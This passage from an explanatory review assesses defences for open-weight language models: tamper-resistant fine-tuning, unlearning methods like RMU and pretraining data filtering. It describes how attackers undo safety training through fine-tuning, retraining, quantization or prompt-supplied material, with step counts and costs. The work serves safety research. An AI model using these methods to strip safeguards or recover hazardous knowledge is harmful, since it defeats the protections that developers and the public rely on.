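The same team then proved that an informed attacker can defeat SpecDef by making the model larger, which undoes most of the slowdown. If the developer's factor is $M$, making the model $k$ times as large reduces it to $M^{1/k}$. A factor of 10,000 falls to 100 in a model twice the size, and to 10 in one four times the size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training.

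Encryption gives the defender a much greater advantage than this. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the work of trying every key and takes the defender almost no extra effort. Here the developer has to square the factor to make the attacker double the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, which aims to prevent accidental misuse, from security against people who are trying to get past the safeguards. They think slowing the training can help with safety, but say that security will need a different kind of method.

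### How the defences compare

Hossain and colleagues also compared defences. The 21 models in their main test included three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the original, one with TAR, and one with CRL, a defence that disrupts the internal signals behind harmful answers.

| Version | General test score before tampering | Worst harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 45% | 0.88 |
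| CRL | 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | 18% | 0.76 |

TAR reduced the harm somewhat, but few developers would accept the loss in general ability. About 8 points of the drop in its general score came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL did not reduce general ability, but it gave almost no protection against malicious tampering. It did help against accidental damage, cutting the average harmfulness after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26.

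In a second experiment, the team added seven published defences to each of three models, using the developers' recommended settings. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. This test may have been unfair to defences designed for weaker attackers, so the team repeated part of it with a much milder attack and tuned two of the defences to resist that attack. One of the two, Booster, cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

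Casper and colleagues report similar results in a wider review, where attackers have consistently undone the leading safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. The most resistant methods last several hundred steps when outsiders test them, while developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. These figures are not directly comparable, because a step often uses dozens of examples, so several hundred steps can involve more than 10,000. TAR's claim was in steps, however, and it does exceed what outside tests found. Dan Hendrycks helped develop TAR and co-wrote the review, so the low estimate does not come only from rivals.

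### Who controls the further training

The developer of a hosted model can also protect it by filtering out harmful requests and answers, watching for misuse, and closing accounts. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model but run the training themselves, so they can screen the customers' examples, mix in safety examples, and test or repair the model afterwards. A defence like Booster may be worth having here, since developers can limit how long customers train and how much harmful data gets in.

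Hosted models are still vulnerable. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can disguise harmful training examples to pass the screening. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), even heavily protected hosted models remain open to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer despite its safety training. But the developer can respond to an attack by changing the filters or withdrawing the model.

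With an open-weight model, the developer loses these controls on release. Users can run the model without the filters, and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) observes that filters could not stop anyone from changing the weights. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making a safeguard nearly as expensive to remove as the whole model would be to retrain. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning are far less expensive than that. The framework, published in November, adds that nobody has yet demonstrated mathematically verifiable limits on a model of frontier size.

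Making a model resist fine-tuning would not be enough either. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to train it, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources. Hossain and colleagues found that one attack on internal signals had comparatively little effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, so such attacks may not always be easier than fine-tuning.

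Developers of open-weight models could plan for the removal of safety fine-tuning by testing what a model can do once it stops refusing requests. Few have published such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that the leading developers ran them thoroughly. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before publishing the weights.

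## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Safety fine-tuning trains a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that an attacker who stripped out the refusals would recover little of it. But in most tests of unlearning so far, much of the knowledge came back, often after further training on text that did not contain it.

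### How the methods work

Most unlearning methods start with a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set contains what the developer wants removed, and the retain set represents everything the model should still be able to do.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the weights to make the words of the forget set less probable. Without a counterweight this soon wrecks the whole model, so developers usually add a second term. The training program then minimizes

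$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the model's average prediction errors on the two sets, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. This version is called gradient difference.

Another method keeps the normal direction of training but trains the model on false statements about the unwanted subject, minimizing $L_{\text{false}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wrote a sentence for every wrong option of a multiple-choice question and trained on all of them. Other versions train the model to say "I don't know" instead.

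Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU trains the model so that text from the forget set produces a meaningless pattern at a chosen layer, while other text produces the same activations as before. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$L = \lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2.$$

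Here $h$ stands for the activations of the model being trained and $h_0$ for those of the original model. The direction $u$ is random but stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets the size of the pattern. The later layers then receive only scrambled input.

None of these formulas measures whether the weights still contain the knowledge. A model that has lost a fact and a model that has learned to block it can reach the same value of $L$.

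Exact unlearning avoids the problem by retraining without the unwanted data. In some versions, the developer splits the training data among several models and combines their answers, so deleting an item requires retraining only the model that saw it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that the developer has to build the system this way from the start, so such methods cannot help with existing models.

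### Retrieved or taught again

Suppose an unlearned model no longer gives the right year for the founding of the World Health Organization. An attacker trains it on some history, and it answers 1948. If the history text mentioned the date, the attacker may have taught it to the model again after unlearning had completely removed it. The speed of the recovery does not show whether the date was removed or hidden, unless someone knows how fast a model that lacked the date would have learned it.

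Deeb and Roger designed their experiment around this difficulty. They first define removal for a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the fact completely only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy applied to a model: the unlearned weights would give no help in telling 1948 from 1949.

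Nobody can calculate that quantity for a real language model, so the researchers looked for signs that it was above zero. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and had the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining could not teach the model the test answers and could only weaken whatever was stopping it from using facts of this kind. If the test score rose, the answers must already have been in the weights.

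The main tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three methods: gradient difference, false answers and RMU. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and examined the model with multiple-choice questions. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining, because practice with the format can raise any model's score:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{exam accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{exam accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

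The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Some of these facts concerned biological, chemical and cyber hazards.

The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which closes 83% of the gap between guessing and the original score.

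To check that retraining on some facts did not teach the model the others, Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test birthdays after training on the rest, not far above guessing. They ran this check only on the birthdays. For the real facts, whether the test facts are independent of the training facts depends on how carefully they chose the questions.

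The birthdays also produced the one good result for unlearning. The researchers had to fine-tune the model on the birthdays before making it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with false answers, about what a model that knew nothing would get, but it was still high with RMU. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This affects how to read many other studies, because the popular benchmark TOFU uses questions about invented authors, which a model learns by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. A method can do well on TOFU and still fail on knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that matters for weapons.

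The researchers still recovered the forgotten dates when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. This suggests that the methods don't fail only because they have to preserve the model's other abilities.

The test can show that knowledge survived, but failing to recover facts doesn't prove they are gone. If a method blocked each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some might not unblock the others. Deeb and Roger tried a case somewhat like this by training a model to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide an ability like programming into independent facts.

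### Loosely related text, rounding and retained images

An attacker may have none of the forgotten facts to train on. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether training on related text could still recover them. They fine-tuned a model on the Harry Potter books, had it unlearn them, and then retrained it on passages without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The retrained model could again name Hermione Granger when asked about her. In a similar experiment with TOFU's invented authors, the model recovered book titles that did not appear in the retraining text.

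Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Stronger unlearning made them less successful, at least for material that the model had learned or refreshed by fine-tuning. In the experiment with authors, retraining for more than about 40 steps also made the attacks less successful.

The same team had models unlearn hazardous material on biology and computer security, then retrained them on general information from public articles. The team made sure this text answered none of the test questions, but the models again produced relevant answers to questions about hazards. Another language model graded those answers, and a relevant answer can still be wrong. This is therefore weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than Deeb and Roger's exam, which had an answer key.

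*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that unlearned knowledge can also return by accident when someone quantizes the model, which rounds its weights. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. When most of the changes are this small, rounding largely restores the original model.

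This may be the clearest evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. Retraining always leaves some doubt about what the new text taught the model. Rounding involves no text, so any fact that reappears must have been recoverable from the unlearned weights. The paper proposes larger training steps on the weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge, so that rounding doesn't erase the changes.

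These experiments on language models lack an exact comparison, because retraining a large model without the forgotten material is too expensive. Small image classifiers are cheap enough to retrain. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, then made them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They also trained a classifier from scratch without those pictures, and it recognized about half of them.

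After unlearning with several well-known methods, the original classifier recognized about half of the forgotten aeroplanes, as did the one trained from scratch, so by that measure the methods had worked. The researchers then trained both classifiers a little more, using only the retained photographs. The unlearned classifier's accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the other's stayed near 50%. The second result shows that the retained photographs alone do not teach a model to recognize the forgotten ones.

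The pictures had to be unusual for this to work, because a classifier trained without 500 typical aeroplanes still recognizes nearly all of them from having seen other aeroplanes, so there is no loss to recover. Rounding did not bring back the forgotten pictures, which suggests that retraining and rounding undo unlearning in different ways. The researchers think language models may be more vulnerable to rounding because they have so many more weights, each of which needs to change very little during unlearning.

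### Attempts at deeper removal

Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that the methods that failed had barely moved the classifier's weights. They therefore tried to push the weights as far as possible from their original values $\theta_0$ while keeping the model accurate on the retained pictures, which amounts to minimizing

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much distance counts. In a simpler version, they added random noise to every weight and then repaired the damage by training on the retained pictures. Both versions resisted retraining much better than the earlier methods did. TAR, the method that trains language models against simulated attacks, added no resistance here.

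The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Removing knowledge moves a model's weights, but SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues' defence against further training, can also move them a long way without removing anything. A developer who reported only how far the weights moved would not have shown that the knowledge was gone.

One hypothesis is that unlearning installs a single block over all the forgotten material, so retraining on any part of it removes the whole block. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to create several separate blocks instead. They divided the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearned A while still training on B and C, then unlearned A and B while still training on C, and finally unlearned all three. Retraining on C should then remove the last block and leave the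 earlier ones in place.

The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-weight model, using questions about hazardous knowledge. The table shows the model's accuracy on one part of the questions after an attacker retrained it on another part. Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, retrained on questions | Layered RMU, retrained on questions | RMU, retrained on ordinary text | Layered RMU, retrained on ordinary text |
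|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

The 26% is close to guessing, so the layers worked well against an attacker who had only questions from C. But ordinary text on the same subject recovered more knowledge than the questions did, and an attacker who started with A did slightly better against the layered version than against plain RMU. Real attackers would probably gather material from all three parts without knowing the order, and under the same theory, this would remove every block. Qian and colleagues add that the method takes more computing, needs careful tuning at each stage, and becomes harder to use as the number of parts grows.

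Two methods from 2026 did better on milder tests. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that made models relearn forgotten TOFU answers more slowly than older methods did, though not as slowly as a model retrained without those answers. The test retrained models on the forgotten answers themselves, which would normally make it hard to tell recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge, but the comparison with the retrained model shows how much was due to teaching. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that with its method, JensUn++, forgotten knowledge did not resurface after further training on retained data in three language models that had unlearned four topics one after another. This result is encouraging because many of Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers failed a similar test. Deeb and Roger's attack is harder to resist because it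 trains on part of the forgotten material.

### Looking behind the answers

If an unlearned model and a retrained one can give equally bad answers, a tester has to look at more than answers. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that stronger suppression alone does not necessarily mean better removal. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found almost no change in the first two-thirds of the layers. The differences appeared near the end, where the model turns its internal signals into words. That fits the idea that unlearning blocks the model from stating facts it still holds, although similar activations do not prove that the facts are still there.

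Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested this more directly. They ran the original model, which knew the fact, and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model. If the original could still produce the answer, the unlearned model's activations must have carried the fact. They then did the same with a model that had never trained on the fact. For each layer they calculated

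$$\text{share erased} = \frac{\text{drop in log-probability with the unlearned model's activations}}{\text{drop with the never-trained model's activations}},$$

limited to between 0 and 1, and averaged the layers, giving more weight to those where the fact mattered most.

The score gave sensible results on models whose training was known. A model that had not been trained on half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50, depending on its size. The researchers also tested how well 20 measures could distinguish 30 models trained on the facts from 30 that were not. Given one model of each kind, their score would rank the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 72% for ROUGE, a common measure of how closely an answer matches the expected wording.

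The score's main weakness is that it requires a model that never saw the data. Lee and colleagues had one because their main test used a small model and TOFU's invented authors, but a developer who wants to check knowledge from pretraining usually has no such model.

In November 2026, Proud and Fram published *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a broad test for the AI company Reflection. They looked for a method that would remove one ability, withstand attempts to restore it and leave related skills alone. For safety, they used harmless stand-ins, such as capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl, on models with up to 8 billion weights. No method met all three conditions.

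In one experiment, researchers trained a model to refuse geography questions and to give a wrong place name if someone removed the refusals. The model refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a much weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the first model whether each one was correct. When the suggestions included the right answer, the first model picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for a model without this training.

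The model clearly retained the capitals, but an attacker would have gained nothing by querying it. Over all 159 questions, this method found the right answer 83.7% of the time, while taking the weaker model's most frequent answer would have scored 85.2%. Without that baseline, the experiment would appear to have extracted hidden knowledge.

RMU had a similar weakness. After the deepest edits, the models did much worse at ranking the true answer as the best completion of a sentence, but when the researchers asked about the options one by one, the models still picked it out every time. All of these edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

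Proud and Fram found it hard to remove a model's skill at Perl cleanly. Editing one layer could cut its success at Perl by about half without much harm to two related languages, Python and Bash. But all five models edited this way regained at least half of the loss after training on eight examples. Editing all 36 layers was difficult to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. In eight of ten later runs, performance in Bash dropped too much before performance in Perl had dropped enough.

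Eight examples can hardly teach a programming language, so the model's skill in Perl had probably survived. But a model that had never learned Perl would be a useful comparison, because it might learn some Perl from eight examples by drawing on its knowledge of Python.

The researchers also found that rounding can mislead testers in two ways. Developers often train models with 32-bit weights, then round them to 16 bits for publication. In early runs with two methods, the saved 16-bit copies showed between a half and a seventh of the effect measured during training. Rounding also wiped out 82% of what the gentlest retraining attack had recovered, while stronger attacks kept nearly all their gains. Testers therefore need to test the exact version that people will download, and a gentle attack's failure on that version is weak evidence that a stronger one would fail.

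Proud and Fram tried four methods that aim to find where a model stores a piece of knowledge and edit only that place. One, PISCES, resisted recovery better than RMU, but so did several edits at random places, which meant the researchers could not show that finding the right place had helped. They conclude that applying unlearning to a finished model cannot by itself support a claim that an open-weight model is safe. Their evidence comes from small models and harmless subjects, but Deeb and Roger's results with real hazard questions point to the same conclusion.

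### What a model can work out

Even exact unlearning has a limit, because a classifier that has never seen a particular picture of a typical aeroplane may still recognize it. Bogen and colleagues argue that people confuse removing the influence of certain training data with preventing certain outputs, although achieving one does not guarantee the other.

A model may still produce a phone number after a developer deletes it from the training data and retrains the model, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs of the character. A model that has learned high-school chemistry could derive the formulas of some toxic molecules even if the formulas were removed, and removing high-school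 chemistry would ruin the model for many harmless purposes.

Users can also supply what the developer removed. Someone who already has a dangerous recipe can paste it into the prompt and ask for help with the difficult parts. The model then needs only general knowledge of chemistry and the ability to reason.

Blocking a model's outputs doesn't remove knowledge, and may require knowledge of what is being blocked. A filter that stops an image generator from drawing Spider-Man has to recognize Spider-Man. Bogen and colleagues compare the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" to an older mistake about computers that Ed Felten named the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer".

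The right goal for unlearning depends on why someone wants it. A person who objects that a company used their data without consent may be satisfied once the data no longer affects the model, even if the model can still infer things about them. A developer worried about weapons would be equally concerned whether the model produced an answer from memory or by reasoning. Anyone who claims that unlearning is irreversible therefore has to specify whether it targets the influence of certain documents or the ability to help with a certain task.

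Deeb and Roger argue that safety may not require removing knowledge completely, because making it hard enough to reach could suffice. They prefer removal as a goal mainly because people tend to overestimate how well a block will hold.

Some removed knowledge is easier to infer than other knowledge. A model can't deduce a random password or an arbitrary date that it was never trained on, but it may need only a few steps to work out a consequence of basic chemistry. Bogen and colleagues show that inference can defeat removal, but they don't measure how often it would do so for dangerous subjects. Measuring that requires a model that was never trained on the dangerous material.

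## Models trained without the dangerous material

If a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, the model holds no hidden copy for an attacker to uncover. This resembles typing "REDACTED" into the source document before producing the page. Unlike a page, however, a model can learn new material, so anyone who has the missing material can train an open-weight model on it after release. As Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power could even train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights makes recovery impossible. Filtered pretraining can make recovery harder, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

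### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. To find that text, they had an existing model list technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. A strict filter discarded all the flagged documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the collection. A milder filter passed them to a small classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

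Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they never showed the model the four options together and instead checked which one it gave the highest probability.

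| Training data | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, then the milder one for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models couldn't compare the answer options, they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they knew almost nothing useful. When they could see the options, they scored about 35%. The difference may come partly from general biology knowledge or test-taking tricks, and partly from documents that the filters missed. Either way, 25% is too low a baseline for judging unlearning.

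Filtering did little harm to general ability. But the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard threat-related test, and none of the models was competitive with others of its size. A developer of a stronger model might notice losses that these tests would not detect.

Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Models that other teams trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, so removing examples does not prevent either. Recipes and laboratory techniques are much more specific, and each appears in few documents.

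### What it took to teach them

To attack the models, the team trained them on the threat-related papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models' protection lasted far longer than that of other methods, which earlier tests had found to fail within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal signals when it reads harmful text.

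Despite the number of steps, this is inexpensive. All four of the team's training runs together took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue of their own result that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

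O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part, and think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training material. Creating the collection of papers and the test questions cost its developers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than these harmless stand-ins. But nobody knows how good the material has to be, and later attackers could reuse what the first one collected.

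Developers of biological models already use filtering as a safeguard. Evo 2, for example, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues used models that read proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to predict hidden letters. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, then tested how hard it was to restore the lost ability with the missing data freely available.

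Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Training on the removed proteins, which are mostly available in public databases, restored the lost performance. This cost $47 to $79 in computing for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, and would cost about $15 at the same prices for one with 650 million. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, though by much less than they improved at viral ones.

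The filtered model regained some of the ability without any viral data. Maiwald and colleagues gave the 3-billion-weight model laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same measurements and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect. But part of what looked like missing viral knowledge was a general skill that the model could learn from permitted data.

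These results measure prediction, and nobody has worked out how much an improvement in prediction would help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

They suggest that recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, because larger models needed more training to recover. The largest model needed up to about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the tokens it had originally trained on. If that share stayed the same, undoing the filter on a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $400,000. That is far less than the cost of retraining, and although most hobbyists couldn't afford it, most governments could. It is unclear whether the share would stay the same, since it grew with model size in the protein study but shrank in experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

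### Material supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory and anyone else could answer using the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary, because filtering had kept the facts out of their weights but had not affected their ability to use information in the prompt.

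Circuit breaking helped here because it made a model bad at using passages about the unwanted subject. Adding it to a filtered model therefore covered a weakness of each method. But no combination the team tested withstood an attacker who first trained the model and then supplied such a passage.

How serious this weakness is depends on what the attacker wants from the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage can read it themselves, so a model that repeats it adds little. A model that could combine several passages and correct the reader's mistakes would add much more, but questions whose answers appear in a single summary don't test for that. The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers for approved users only.

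### Removing words instead of documents

Filters that remove whole documents miss unwanted material quoted in other documents. Alec Radford and colleagues trained the early language model GPT-2 on English web pages, yet it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that removed French documents would have kept those pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the model's knowledge of biology intact. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. The training program hid these tokens from the model and never trained it to predict them.

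With 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. A model trained with whole documents filtered out matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the researchers found no noticeable loss in science outside biology and medicine. The model also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model, so a model doesn't have to know a subject well to recognize and decline questions about it.

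The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model knew at release, which is a poor guide to how long it would take to learn. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to bring the filtered model level with the unfiltered model on medical text as to do the same for a model whose medical knowledge had been suppressed with RMU, an unlearning method. With whole-document filtering, the factor was only 1.5. Both kinds of filtering resisted retraining better than RMU did, but by far less than a factor of 7,000.

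### Training against the subject from the start

Filtering leaves the model ignorant of a subject but doesn't make the subject harder to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make it harder to learn as well, again with medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. The ordinary training between these steps could repair the damage that gradient ascent does to other abilities.

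They then trained each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it could predict such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and DETER | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
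| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

At the largest size, RMU applied after filtered pretraining raised the number to only 0.15 million, and the number for token filtering was 0.23 million. DETER's advantage also grew with every increase in size. This would matter a great deal if it continued in much larger models, but four small models, each pretrained once, are not enough evidence that it would. Glarou and Jaggi also used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the four sizes are not exactly comparable.

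DETER's side effects were modest. At the largest size, it barely changed the model's error on general text. The model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone, but better than with token filtering.

Even a 20-fold increase leaves the amount of text small. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the filtered model caught up after training on roughly one novel's worth of text, and the DETER model after about 20 novels' worth, or 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Every method tested failed within the budget allowed to the attacker.

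The models here and in Deep Ignorance differed in size and subject, and the researchers measured recovery differently, so the gap between 2 million and 305 million tokens does not show that DETER is weaker. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical articles well. A model can get better at that partly by picking up the articles' style, but it needs more than style to answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past the point of recovery, the DETER model still answered medical questions worse than the model with document filtering alone. An attacker who wants correct answers would therefore probably need more text than the table suggests.

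### Zero information and fast learning

The experiments so far have measured how much training an attacker needs. A proof that this training must be slow would be better. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the idea behind perfect secrecy does not provide one, because a released model that contains no information about a subject is not necessarily slow to learn it. Rosati had also led the work on SpecDef, which tried to slow an attacker's training directly.

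Like Deeb and Roger, they use mutual information, counted in bits. For a right answer $Y$ and a model's output $Z$, it is

$$I(Y; Z) = \sum_{y,z} P(y,z)\, \log_2 \frac{P(y,z)}{P(y)\,P(z)}.$$

If $Y$ is a fair coin flip and the output always matches it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the output matches 90% of the time, the mutual information is about half a bit. It is zero only when the output and $Y$ are independent, so that $P(y,z) = P(y)P(z)$ for every pair and the output does not help predict the flip.

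If a developer draws a set of harmful documents separately from the rest of the data and filters out all of them before training, the model's weights don't depend on what those documents contained. But the model may still learn much of what it needs to understand the subject from the remaining text.

An example with a single weight shows how little a zero guarantees. Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the right answer $Y$ equal $X$. The model outputs $aX$, where $a$ is its only weight, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is then always 0, so it reveals nothing about the answer, however much computing power an attacker has.

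Now the attacker trains the model on examples with the right answers. Because $Y = X$ and $X^2 = 1$, the error on any example is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - Y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2.$$

At $a = 0$ the slope of this error is $-1$. Training moves the weight against the slope, so one step of size 1 takes $a$ from 0 to 1. The model now outputs $X$ and is right every time. Because this model also started with zero information, zero information alone cannot guarantee that relearning takes more than one step.

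A slightly larger model shows that zero information doesn't imply fast learning either. Let the output be $abX$, with two weights. If the developer releases it with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one step again restores the right answers. With both weights at 0, the slope is zero in every direction and ordinary training never moves them. Both versions output 0 for every input and reveal equally little. (The attacker could still defeat the stuck version by setting $b$ to 1 by hand.)

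The example is easier than any real subject because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. A question about someone's birthday doesn't contain the birthday. If a model's weights hold no information about an arbitrary date, an attacker who doesn't know the date can't get it from the model, however long the training lasts. Deeb and Roger tested for this protection. The attacker in the example already has the right answers and wants a model that can use them. That attacker cares about how quickly the model learns, which mutual information doesn't measure.

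Ordinary pretraining can help a model learn a task quickly even if it has never practised it. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to tell world news from business news. Starting from its published weights, it reached their target after about 75 steps, while the same network starting from random weights had not reached it after 1,000. The pretraining data may have included similar articles, so this isn't a perfect test of learning without prior exposure. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* reports a similar pattern in a model that had never been trained on the facts in question. Several unlearning methods lowered its score at release, but it still learned the facts when the researchers fine-tuned it.

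### Deep Ignorance tested again

Rosati and colleagues then returned to the Deep Ignorance models. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to further training. The researchers rewrote the filtered model into an equivalent form, without any training or data, and attacked both forms. They also rewrote the unfiltered model into a form that learns more slowly.

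The researchers attacked each model by training it for 293 steps on 1,172 multiple-choice questions about threat-related biology. They tested the resulting models on 100 other questions and repeated each attack three times.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
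| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

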